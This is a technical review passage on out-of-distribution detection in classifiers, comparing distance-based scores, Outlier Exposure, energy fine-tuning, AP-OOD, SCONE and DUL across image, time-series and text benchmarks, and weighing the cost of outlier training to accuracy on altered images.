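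SNGP's output layer is an approximate Gaussian process. In an exact Gaussian process with a standard distance-based kernel, the average logit returns to zero far from the training data, and its variance returns to the prior value. A cat-dog classifier of this exact kind would assign 50% to each class for an aeroplane whose features lie far from those of every cat and dog, even if it had never trained on aeroplanes.

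Two related methods, DUQ and DDU, use simpler outputs. DUQ learns a centre for each class and gives an input a score that falls with its distance d from the nearest centre. In a simplified form, the score is exp(−d²/2), which is 0.61 at d = 1 and 0.01 at d = 3. A penalty on the network's gradients keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. DDU trains an ordinary classifier with spectral normalisation, then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class. Low density indicates epistemic uncertainty, while the entropy of the class probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty.

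The weakness of the distance guarantee is that it relies on pixel distances between images. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left can change the pixel values more than replacing it with a dog of the same colour. A classifier has to give the moved cat the same label and the dog a different one, so preserving pixel distances doesn't ensure that an unfamiliar animal gets features far from those of the training images.

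Distance alone also can't be used to tell how often the network will be wrong. Janis Postels and colleagues tested methods of this type in 2021 and found that they detected OOD inputs well but were poorly calibrated under distribution shift. For example, blurred photos of cats and cartoons of cats might be equally far from the training data, yet the network might classify 90% of the photos correctly and only 50% of the cartoons. A confidence score based only on distance would be the same for both.

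Distances between ordinary features also give mixed results. On OpenOOD, the distance to the nearest training examples had the highest near-OOD AUROC (90.6%) of any score applied to an already trained CIFAR-10 classifier. On the full ImageNet, it reached only 71.1%, compared with 76.0% for softmax confidence.

### Plant diseases

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared explicit and implicit methods on photographs of apple leaves, which the classifier sorted into healthy leaves and four diseases. All the networks were ResNet-18s that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The explicit methods trained on 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, and the test outliers were cars, textures and flowers from other datasets. The table shows AUROC:

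| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | No | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score | No | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes/no outputs | No | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| None class | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The third row replaces the softmax function with a separate yes/no output for each class, so that all the outputs can be "no". This change alone helped a lot. The none class also used separate outputs, so the third row is its fairest baseline. Compared with that row, adding the outliers raised the AUROC on flowers from 79.4% to 99.9%.

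The none class clearly performs best here. Shah treats it as an upper bound and excludes it when naming the best method, because it needs labelled outliers. But Outlier Exposure and energy-based fine-tuning use the same 1,600 images and also need them labelled as outliers, so there is no good reason to exclude the none class. However, the three explicit methods started from different weights and used different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their targets.

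As with house numbers, the near-perfect results are probably due largely to the narrow ID data. Flowers are the test outliers closest to the ID data, but a leaf with an unfamiliar disease would be much harder to detect. Shah removed images with rarer labels or several labels from the original dataset, and some of these might have made a more realistic near-OOD test.

A distance score narrows the gap between the explicit and implicit methods. Shah measured how far each image's features were from those of its five nearest training images. With the ordinary classifier, this score had an AUROC of 81% on flowers, almost as good as Outlier Exposure. The size of the improvement over softmax confidence is uncertain, because the AUROC for softmax confidence is 58% in the text but 41.5% in the main table. After energy-based fine-tuning, the distance score reached 98%, so training on outliers seems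 to have improved the features as well as the score.

Shah also tried WOODS, which trains on an unlabelled mixture of ID images and outliers, such as a deployed classifier might collect. Performance was much worse without knowing which images were outliers. WOODS used the same outliers but reached only 76.2% on flowers, slightly below separate yes/no outputs trained without outliers.

### Time series with the outliers swapped

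Lunardi and colleagues used different kinds of outliers for training and testing. They took 158 time-series datasets, such as heart signals, movements and sounds, and treated each in turn as the ID data. Near-OOD series came from other datasets of the same type, and far-OOD series came from datasets of other types. They trained on far-OOD series to test near-OOD detection, and vice versa.

Their network processes each series both as a sequence over time and as a set of frequencies. It scales the features to length one, and training pushes the features of each class toward a shared direction. An extra loss on the training outliers pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same outlier and pushes them away from those of other series, including ID ones. The table gives the FPR95 with a Mahalanobis score, counting ID series as positives. MixOE adds blends of ID series and outliers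 to the training data.

| Data and test outliers | No outliers | With outliers | With outliers and MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single variable, near-OOD | 12.91% | 12.56% | 12.54% |
| Single variable, far-OOD | 2.12% | 1.90% | 1.92% |
| Several variables, near-OOD | 6.05% | 4.94% | 4.88% |
| Several variables, far-OOD | 3.30% | 4.21% | 3.03% |

Training on a different kind of outlier usually helped slightly, by at most 1.1 points, but it made results worse in one of the four settings. In that setting, the FPR95 fell slightly for each of the five main types of series but rose from 1.32% to 5.55% for a group of miscellaneous types. An average can therefore hide cases where outlier training fails on a particular kind of input.

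The pool of near-OOD series used in the swap was smaller and less varied than the far-OOD pool, so the harm might come from having too few outliers rather than the wrong kind. MixOE removed the harm, which is consistent with a lack of variety being the cause.

Outliers also couldn't replace good features for the ID classes. With the same kind of distance score, a network trained only to separate ID series from outliers had an FPR95 of 13.27% on near-OOD series with several variables, more than twice that of the full network trained without outliers.

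### Adding outliers to a text detector

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that can work without outliers but can also use any that are available. The detector uses the features that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) to measure how unusual the whole text is.

Earlier detectors often averaged the features over all the tokens, which can hide an anomaly. Suppose each ID text has one token at (1, 1) and another at (−1, −1), and each outlier has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0). AP-OOD instead learns directions in feature space and gives more weight to tokens that point along them. For the direction (1, 1), the ID tokens have dot products of 2 and −2, and both outlier tokens have dot products of 0. If the weights are proportional to the exponentials of these dot products, the weighted average is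 1.93 for the ID text and 0 for the outlier, which separates the two.

To compute its score d², the detector takes the difference between a text's weighted average and the ID data's along each learned direction, squares it, and sums the results. When outliers are available, training uses the usual cross-entropy, with exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is ID. In the example, d² is 0 for the ID text and about 3.7 for the outlier, so the probabilities are 1 and 0.02.

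In the first experiment, the ID data were BBC news articles that a language model had learned to summarise. The training outliers came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and the test outliers were other news articles, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. With ID texts as the positives, AP-OOD's mean FPR95 without outlier training was 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. Training with 10,000 outliers reduced AP-OOD's mean to 0.1%.

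With just eight training outliers, nearly every method detected the easiest cases, the Reddit posts and dialogues, almost perfectly, though AP-OOD already did so with none. The larger sets mattered more for the other news articles. AP-OOD's FPR95 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail fell from 12.9% to 0.05%. C4 probably contains many news articles from similar websites, so the training outliers may again resemble the test outliers.

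Results for an English-to-French translation model were less uniform. This experiment used 100,000 training outliers from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. The FPR95 figures below use the features of the English input:

| Test outliers | No outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Film subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Computing | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| News from 2014 | 95.1% | 63.2% |
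| Medicine | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Law | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Mean of all eight sets | 75.3% | 49.4% |

The average improved greatly, but detection of medical and legal texts got worse at this threshold. On legal texts, the detector became slightly worse than random scoring, which would give 95%. The translation model's training data include proceedings of the European Parliament, so legal English may well resemble the ID data more than it resembles ordinary web pages. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of training outliers determines the boundary the detector learns.

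Even the "no outliers" results depend on outliers to some extent, because these detectors used them for tuning, though not for training. The group chose AP-OOD's settings by testing different versions on held-out texts from the same collections that supplied the training outliers.

### Do pretrained models make training outliers unnecessary?

A pretrained model learns from a large general dataset, then adapts to a narrower task. Its features may already separate kinds of inputs that the narrower task doesn't include, which could make training on outliers less useful.

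The plant experiment gives some support to this idea, because the apple-leaf classifier's features separated flowers from leaves much better than its softmax confidence did. Pretraining on ImageNet may explain why, but Shah didn't test a network without pretraining. Training on outliers still improved those features. It also helped AP-OOD in the summarisation experiment, which started from a pretrained language model.

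Vision-language models such as CLIP can also detect outliers without a training set of outliers. CLIP learns from captioned images to give matching images and texts similar features. It can then classify cats and dogs without further training by comparing a photograph with the texts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". A photograph that matches neither text well is probably an outlier. Adding texts for other things, such as "a photo of an aeroplane", gives the detector information about outliers without any outlier images.

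But CLIP was trained on a huge range of captioned web images, which surely include aeroplanes, so it has already learned from labelled examples of the class that the test treats as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues include CLIP and another large pretrained model, DINOv2, in their benchmark, but note that these are exceptions to its usual rule of training only on in-distribution images. They describe the tests as an initial inspection. If a pretrained model beats an outlier-trained network that started from random weights, the pretrained model's much larger dataset could be the reason. A fairer test would compare one pretrained model with and without outlier training, using test outliers that are absent from the pretraining data.

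A model may fail to recognise a class as an outlier even if it saw that class during pretraining. The apple-leaf classifier was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes several kinds of car, but its softmax confidence separated cars from leaves no better than chance. After adapting to leaves, the network no longer had an output for cars, and its confidence didn't reflect what it had learned about them.

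For general language models, it can be unclear what counts as OOD. Hofmann and colleagues used Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a very broad collection of text called the Pile, to test detectors without outlier training, and treated the whole Pile as ID data. AP-OOD detected Twitter posts with an AUROC of 99.1% but company annual reports with only 68.1%. The Pile includes a large sample of web pages, so it may well contain text similar to those reports. Choosing training outliers for such a model is just as hard, because almost any ordinary text might resemble something in its training data.

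## What does training on outliers cost?

Training on outliers often leaves a classifier's accuracy on ordinary ID images almost unchanged, but it can make the classifier much worse at labelling altered images, such as a noisy photograph of a cat. Someone also has to collect the outliers and remove any ID images from them.

### Accuracy on altered images

Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with Outlier Exposure, using outliers from TIN-597, the 597 ImageNet classes that OpenOOD uses. Both networks trained from scratch for 100 epochs. The outlier term had a weight of λ = 0.5, and the results are averages over three runs.

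They then measured accuracy on three collections that share CIFAR-10's classes. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to CIFAR-10's test images. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain photographs from other sources. Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these collections, and it also significantly reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It improved detection on most of six datasets of unfamiliar images, but not on MNIST.

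Two of the three collections may exaggerate the harm from training on outliers. All of STL-10's labelled photographs and most of CINIC-10's come from ImageNet, as do the training outliers. The network could therefore lower its training loss by becoming uncertain about anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet photograph, including a valid picture of a cat. The third collection, CIFAR-10-C, doesn't have this problem.

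### How uncertainty spreads to valid images

In theory, Outlier Exposure shouldn't change any predicted labels. The optimal classifier blends the ordinary class probabilities with the uniform distribution, which narrows the gaps between classes but keeps their order. Suppose a noisy photograph of a cat has a 5% probability of being in-distribution (p(i|x) = 0.05), and the ordinary class probabilities are 90% cat and 10% dog. The blend is 52% cat and 48% dog, so the predicted label is still "cat".

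But the difference between the two logits has fallen from 2.2 to 0.08, and a real network only approximates the optimum. An error of 0.1 in that difference would rarely have changed the prediction before, but now it can change it from cat to dog. The training data may also contain nothing like a noisy cat, in which case the prediction depends on whether the network generalises from the clean cats or from the outliers.

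Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, argue that this conflict is inherent in the objective. They prove that

cross-entropy on altered images ≥ C − √2 · E[√(L_out − log K)] − 2d

where L_out is the Outlier Exposure penalty on a test outlier, which can't be lower than log K. The term d is the largest amount by which two networks of the same type can disagree more about altered images than about outliers. As the network becomes more uncertain about outliers, the middle term shrinks to zero and the lower bound rises.

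The bound is weak, however. With ten classes, unambiguous labels and a type of network that can make uniform predictions, their proof gives C = 0.8, so the bound is below zero whenever d exceeds 0.4. For flexible networks d could be close to 1, because two of them can make the same predictions for every aeroplane and still label noisy cats differently. Zhang and colleagues reply that some outliers closely resemble altered images, which should keep d small. The bound also concerns cross-entropy, which can rise without any predicted label changing. For example, it rises from 0.11 to 0.65 when a network's confidence in a correct label falls from 90% to 52%.

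### Why reports of the cost differ

The experiments in the same paper are more convincing than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned already trained CIFAR classifiers with Outlier Exposure for 20 passes. They measured accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same images with added Gaussian noise. FPR95 here counts in-distribution images as positives.

| ID data | Training outliers | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
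|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | All of ImageNet | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 95.9% | 80.5% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.0% | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | All of ImageNet | 80.2% | 45.5% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.2% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | None | 85.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | Other 800 classes | 84.9% | 74.8% | 53.6% |

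Most of the apparent conflict between studies comes from differences in the images they tested. Hendrycks and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure barely changed accuracy, and Malinin and Gales got a slightly lower error with outliers and their reverse loss, but both results are for ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images also stayed within 0.2 points of the original here, while accuracy on noisy images fell by up to 15 points.

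It is still unclear why Li and colleagues found a significant loss on ordinary images as well. The training schedule is a more likely cause than the weight λ or the choice of outliers. Li and colleagues trained from scratch, while Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues mostly fine-tuned finished classifiers. But the networks differed too, and none of these experiments varies the schedule alone. The weight is probably not the reason, since Hendrycks and colleagues also used 0.5 for images. The choice of outliers doesn't explain the loss either, because Zhang and colleagues lost only 0.2 points with TIN-597.

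The choice of outlier set seems to affect accuracy on noisy images. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class, so using all of ImageNet trains the network to be uncertain about many images that belong to CIFAR-10 classes. This lowered accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images by 14.8 points, compared with 6.8 for TIN-597. On CIFAR-100, the two sets did about equally badly. On ImageNet-200, Outlier Exposure barely reduced accuracy, perhaps because the ID images and outliers came from the same collection and the network couldn't separate them by their general appearance. It also improved detection much less there.

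A smaller λ raises the error less and can keep most of the benefit. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, whose baseline differs from the one in the table, λ = 0.0005 cut the FPR95 from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. With λ = 0.5, the FPR95 fell only slightly further, to 5.6%, but the error rose by more than twice as much, to 18.5%.

### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

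Li and colleagues see the loss of accuracy as part of a deeper problem. A classifier of cats and dogs learns features that separate the two, and its probabilities express uncertainty about which label is right. OOD detection requires deciding whether an image came from a different source than the training data. If these two kinds of uncertainty can differ, even a perfect estimate of uncertainty about the label will sometimes give the wrong answer about the source.

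A classifier can be unsure about an ID image and confident about an outlier. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. They also tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three sets of outliers. The threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the outliers, because the classifiers were confident about them. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when classifiers are trained with noisy labels, the ID images they mislabel with low confidence also get scores like those of outliers.

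One of their examples is less persuasive. They count it as a failure that a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was confident on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same labels as the model's training data, so we would want a model that generalises well to be confident on it. They criticise Outlier Exposure for damaging this same ability to generalise.

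Under these premises, using label uncertainty to detect outliers unavoidably produces some errors, but it can still be a useful signal. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier often detects outliers with an AUROC of around 90%, because images that fit no class also tend to leave it unsure between classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the optimal output under Outlier Exposure still depends on p(i|x), the probability that the input is ID, although the classifier's confidence mixes this with label uncertainty. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they extend the argument to Outlier Exposure on the grounds that the network can still choose only among the ID classes.

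Outlier training estimates p(i|x) only relative to the sampled outliers, though. Li and colleagues show how much this matters with an example. Suppose ID inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers have mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring each number by its true ID density gives an AUROC of 86%. The best possible score ranks larger numbers as more likely to be outliers, which gives 92%. A network trained on these outliers would learn that score. But if the test outliers had a mean of −2, the learned score would have an AUROC of 8%, while the density would still give 86%.

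The same thing happens with image features. Li and colleagues selected the 32 feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one set of new classes. Using only those directions improved detection of that set but worsened detection of textures, plants and animals. Their objection is therefore right about which outliers a network will recognise, but outlier training can still estimate where an input came from.

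Their paper seems to have no direct published reply, but other work disagrees about what a detector should reject. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should reject images with some covariate shifts, such as an artefact that makes the image unusable. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) aims to reject whatever the classifier can't handle well, whether the cause is a new class or a new style. For that purpose, uncertainty about the label is close to the right thing to measure. A noisy image of a cat would be worth rejecting if the network would probably mislabel it, but that doesn't justify training that makes the network mislabel it more often.

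### Training for detection and accuracy together

One remedy is to keep a large gap between in-distribution images and the point where the detector starts rejecting images. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) do this in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* for a classifier that trains on unlabelled images from its working environment. These images are easy to collect, but they include altered pictures of known classes as well as real outliers.

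In their main experiment, half of this pool consisted of noisy CIFAR-10 images, 10% were outliers such as house numbers, and the rest were ordinary CIFAR-10 images. These are the results with house numbers as the outliers:

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier training, energy score | 94.8% | 75.1% | 35.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.7% | 37.6% | 0.8% |
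| Energy-based fine-tuning | 90.2% | 20.7% | 0.9% |
| WOODS | 94.9% | 52.8% | 2.1% |
| SCONE | 94.7% | 84.7% | 10.9% |

Outlier Exposure halved accuracy on noisy images because it treated thousands of noisy images of cats and trucks in the pool as outliers. WOODS, which allows for ordinary in-distribution images in the pool, reduced accuracy less. When the pool contained no noisy images, WOODS did not reduce accuracy on noisy images, which was 76.4%.

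SCONE, by Bai and colleagues, adds a margin to WOODS. The detector rejects images with positive energy, and training requires nearly all ID images to have an energy well below zero, which makes their correct logits larger. If a noisy image of a cat has features close to those of a clean one, its "cat" logit should also be larger.

They prove that this works for two classes under some assumptions. Suppose every altered image has features within a distance δ of those of a clean image of the same class, and the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the model classifies every clean image correctly with an energy below −log 2 − Lδ/2, it also classifies every altered image correctly. With L = 1 and δ = 4, the energy must be below −2.7, which makes the logits of a clean image differ by more than 4. Moving a distance of 4 changes that difference by at most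 4, so it can't change which logit is larger.

The proof also concludes that the detector accepts the altered images, but this follows trivially from its assumption that the two logits always sum to zero. Under that assumption, the energy never exceeds −log 2, so a detector that rejects only positive energies would accept every image, including every aeroplane.

In the experiments, a larger margin improved accuracy but worsened detection. Changing the margin from 0 to −10 raised accuracy on noisy images from 52.8% to 84.7%, but it also raised the FPR95 from 2.1% to 10.9%. At −20, the FPR95 reached 19.0% with no further gain in accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the margin raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3% and the FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%.

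These tests are also easy, because the pool contained the same type of noise and the same kind of outlier as the test data. Even so, on one set of scenes, SCONE had an FPR95 of 10.2%, worse than the 8.3% of a classifier that never trained on outliers.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different remedy, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL). It treats the classifier's outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution and trains the network to lower the precision (the sum of the parameters) on outliers without changing the average class probabilities. For a school bus, the parameters for truck, cat and dog might go from (80, 10, 10) to (8, 1, 1). The network still gives "truck" an 80% probability, but the precision falls from 100 to 10, which marks the bus as unfamiliar.

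With TIN-597 as outliers for CIFAR-10, DUL had an accuracy of 87.9% on noisy images and an FPR95 of 6.9%, both better than Outlier Exposure's. With all of ImageNet as outliers, DUL's FPR95 was 5.9%, worse than the 3.6% for energy-based fine-tuning, but energy-based fine-tuning had an accuracy of only 79.0% on noisy images. On ImageNet-200, DUL's FPR95 was 49.1%, only 2.5 points better than that of a simple score without outlier training. With DUL, users have to check the precision as well as the class probabilities, since a high probability no longer means that an image is familiar.

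Energy-based fine-tuning harms accuracy even though its optimum leaves the ordinary class probabilities intact. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the path that training takes. Raising the energy of an outlier means lowering its logits, and the gradient lowers each one in proportion to its class probability. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Lowering them by 0.88 and 0.12 gives 78% and 22%, a flatter prediction, which the loss doesn't require. Adding DUL's penalty on changes to the class probabilities raised noisy accuracy from 79.0% to 87.5%, but it also raised the FPR95 from 3.6% to 6.2% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.9 points. The same penalty nearly cancelled the benefit of Outlier Exposure, raising its FPR95 from 6.6% to 29.6%, because Outlier Exposure works by changing those probabilities.

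A third approach is to detect outliers outside the classifier's output layer, as BootOOD does with an extra output head. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on ordinary in-distribution images stays the same or improves. The head still changes the features the classifier uses, so accuracy on altered images could fall. A completely separate discriminator can't affect the classifier's labels, but in experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues it detected outliers less well than one that shared features with the classifier. The separate discriminator could also reject noisy cat images that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and accuracy figures don't include these rejections.

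### Collecting and cleaning the outliers

Outlier training also takes more computation. In each training step, Li and colleagues used 256 outliers alongside 128 ID images, so the network processed three times as many images as in ordinary training. Fine-tuning takes much less computation. Zhang and colleagues trained the original classifier for 200 passes and fine-tuned it with outliers for 20. Scores that work on a finished classifier need no extra training, and Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compare 21 of them in *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

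*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) says that needing natural outliers limits where people can use Outlier Exposure. With a large web collection, the difficulty is choosing which images to use. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists several selection methods, including one that clusters the collection to get a varied sample and POEM, which looks for the most informative outliers. Such selection can't make up for an unsuitable collection. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, POEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 3.3% with all of ImageNet but 24.3% with TIN-597.

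Cleaning a collection by class is easy if the images have labels, as ImageNet's do. Without labels, someone has to look at the images or use an automatic filter. At five seconds per image, checking 50,000 photographs would take one person about 70 hours, and medical scans would need a specialist. An automatic filter has to separate unusual cats from animals that merely resemble cats, which is close to the problem that training on outliers is supposed to solve.

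People may not need to check every example. With a method called AHA, they label only those from the region where altered images and new classes are hardest to tell apart. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) reports that AHA outperforms SCONE on mixed, unlabelled data.
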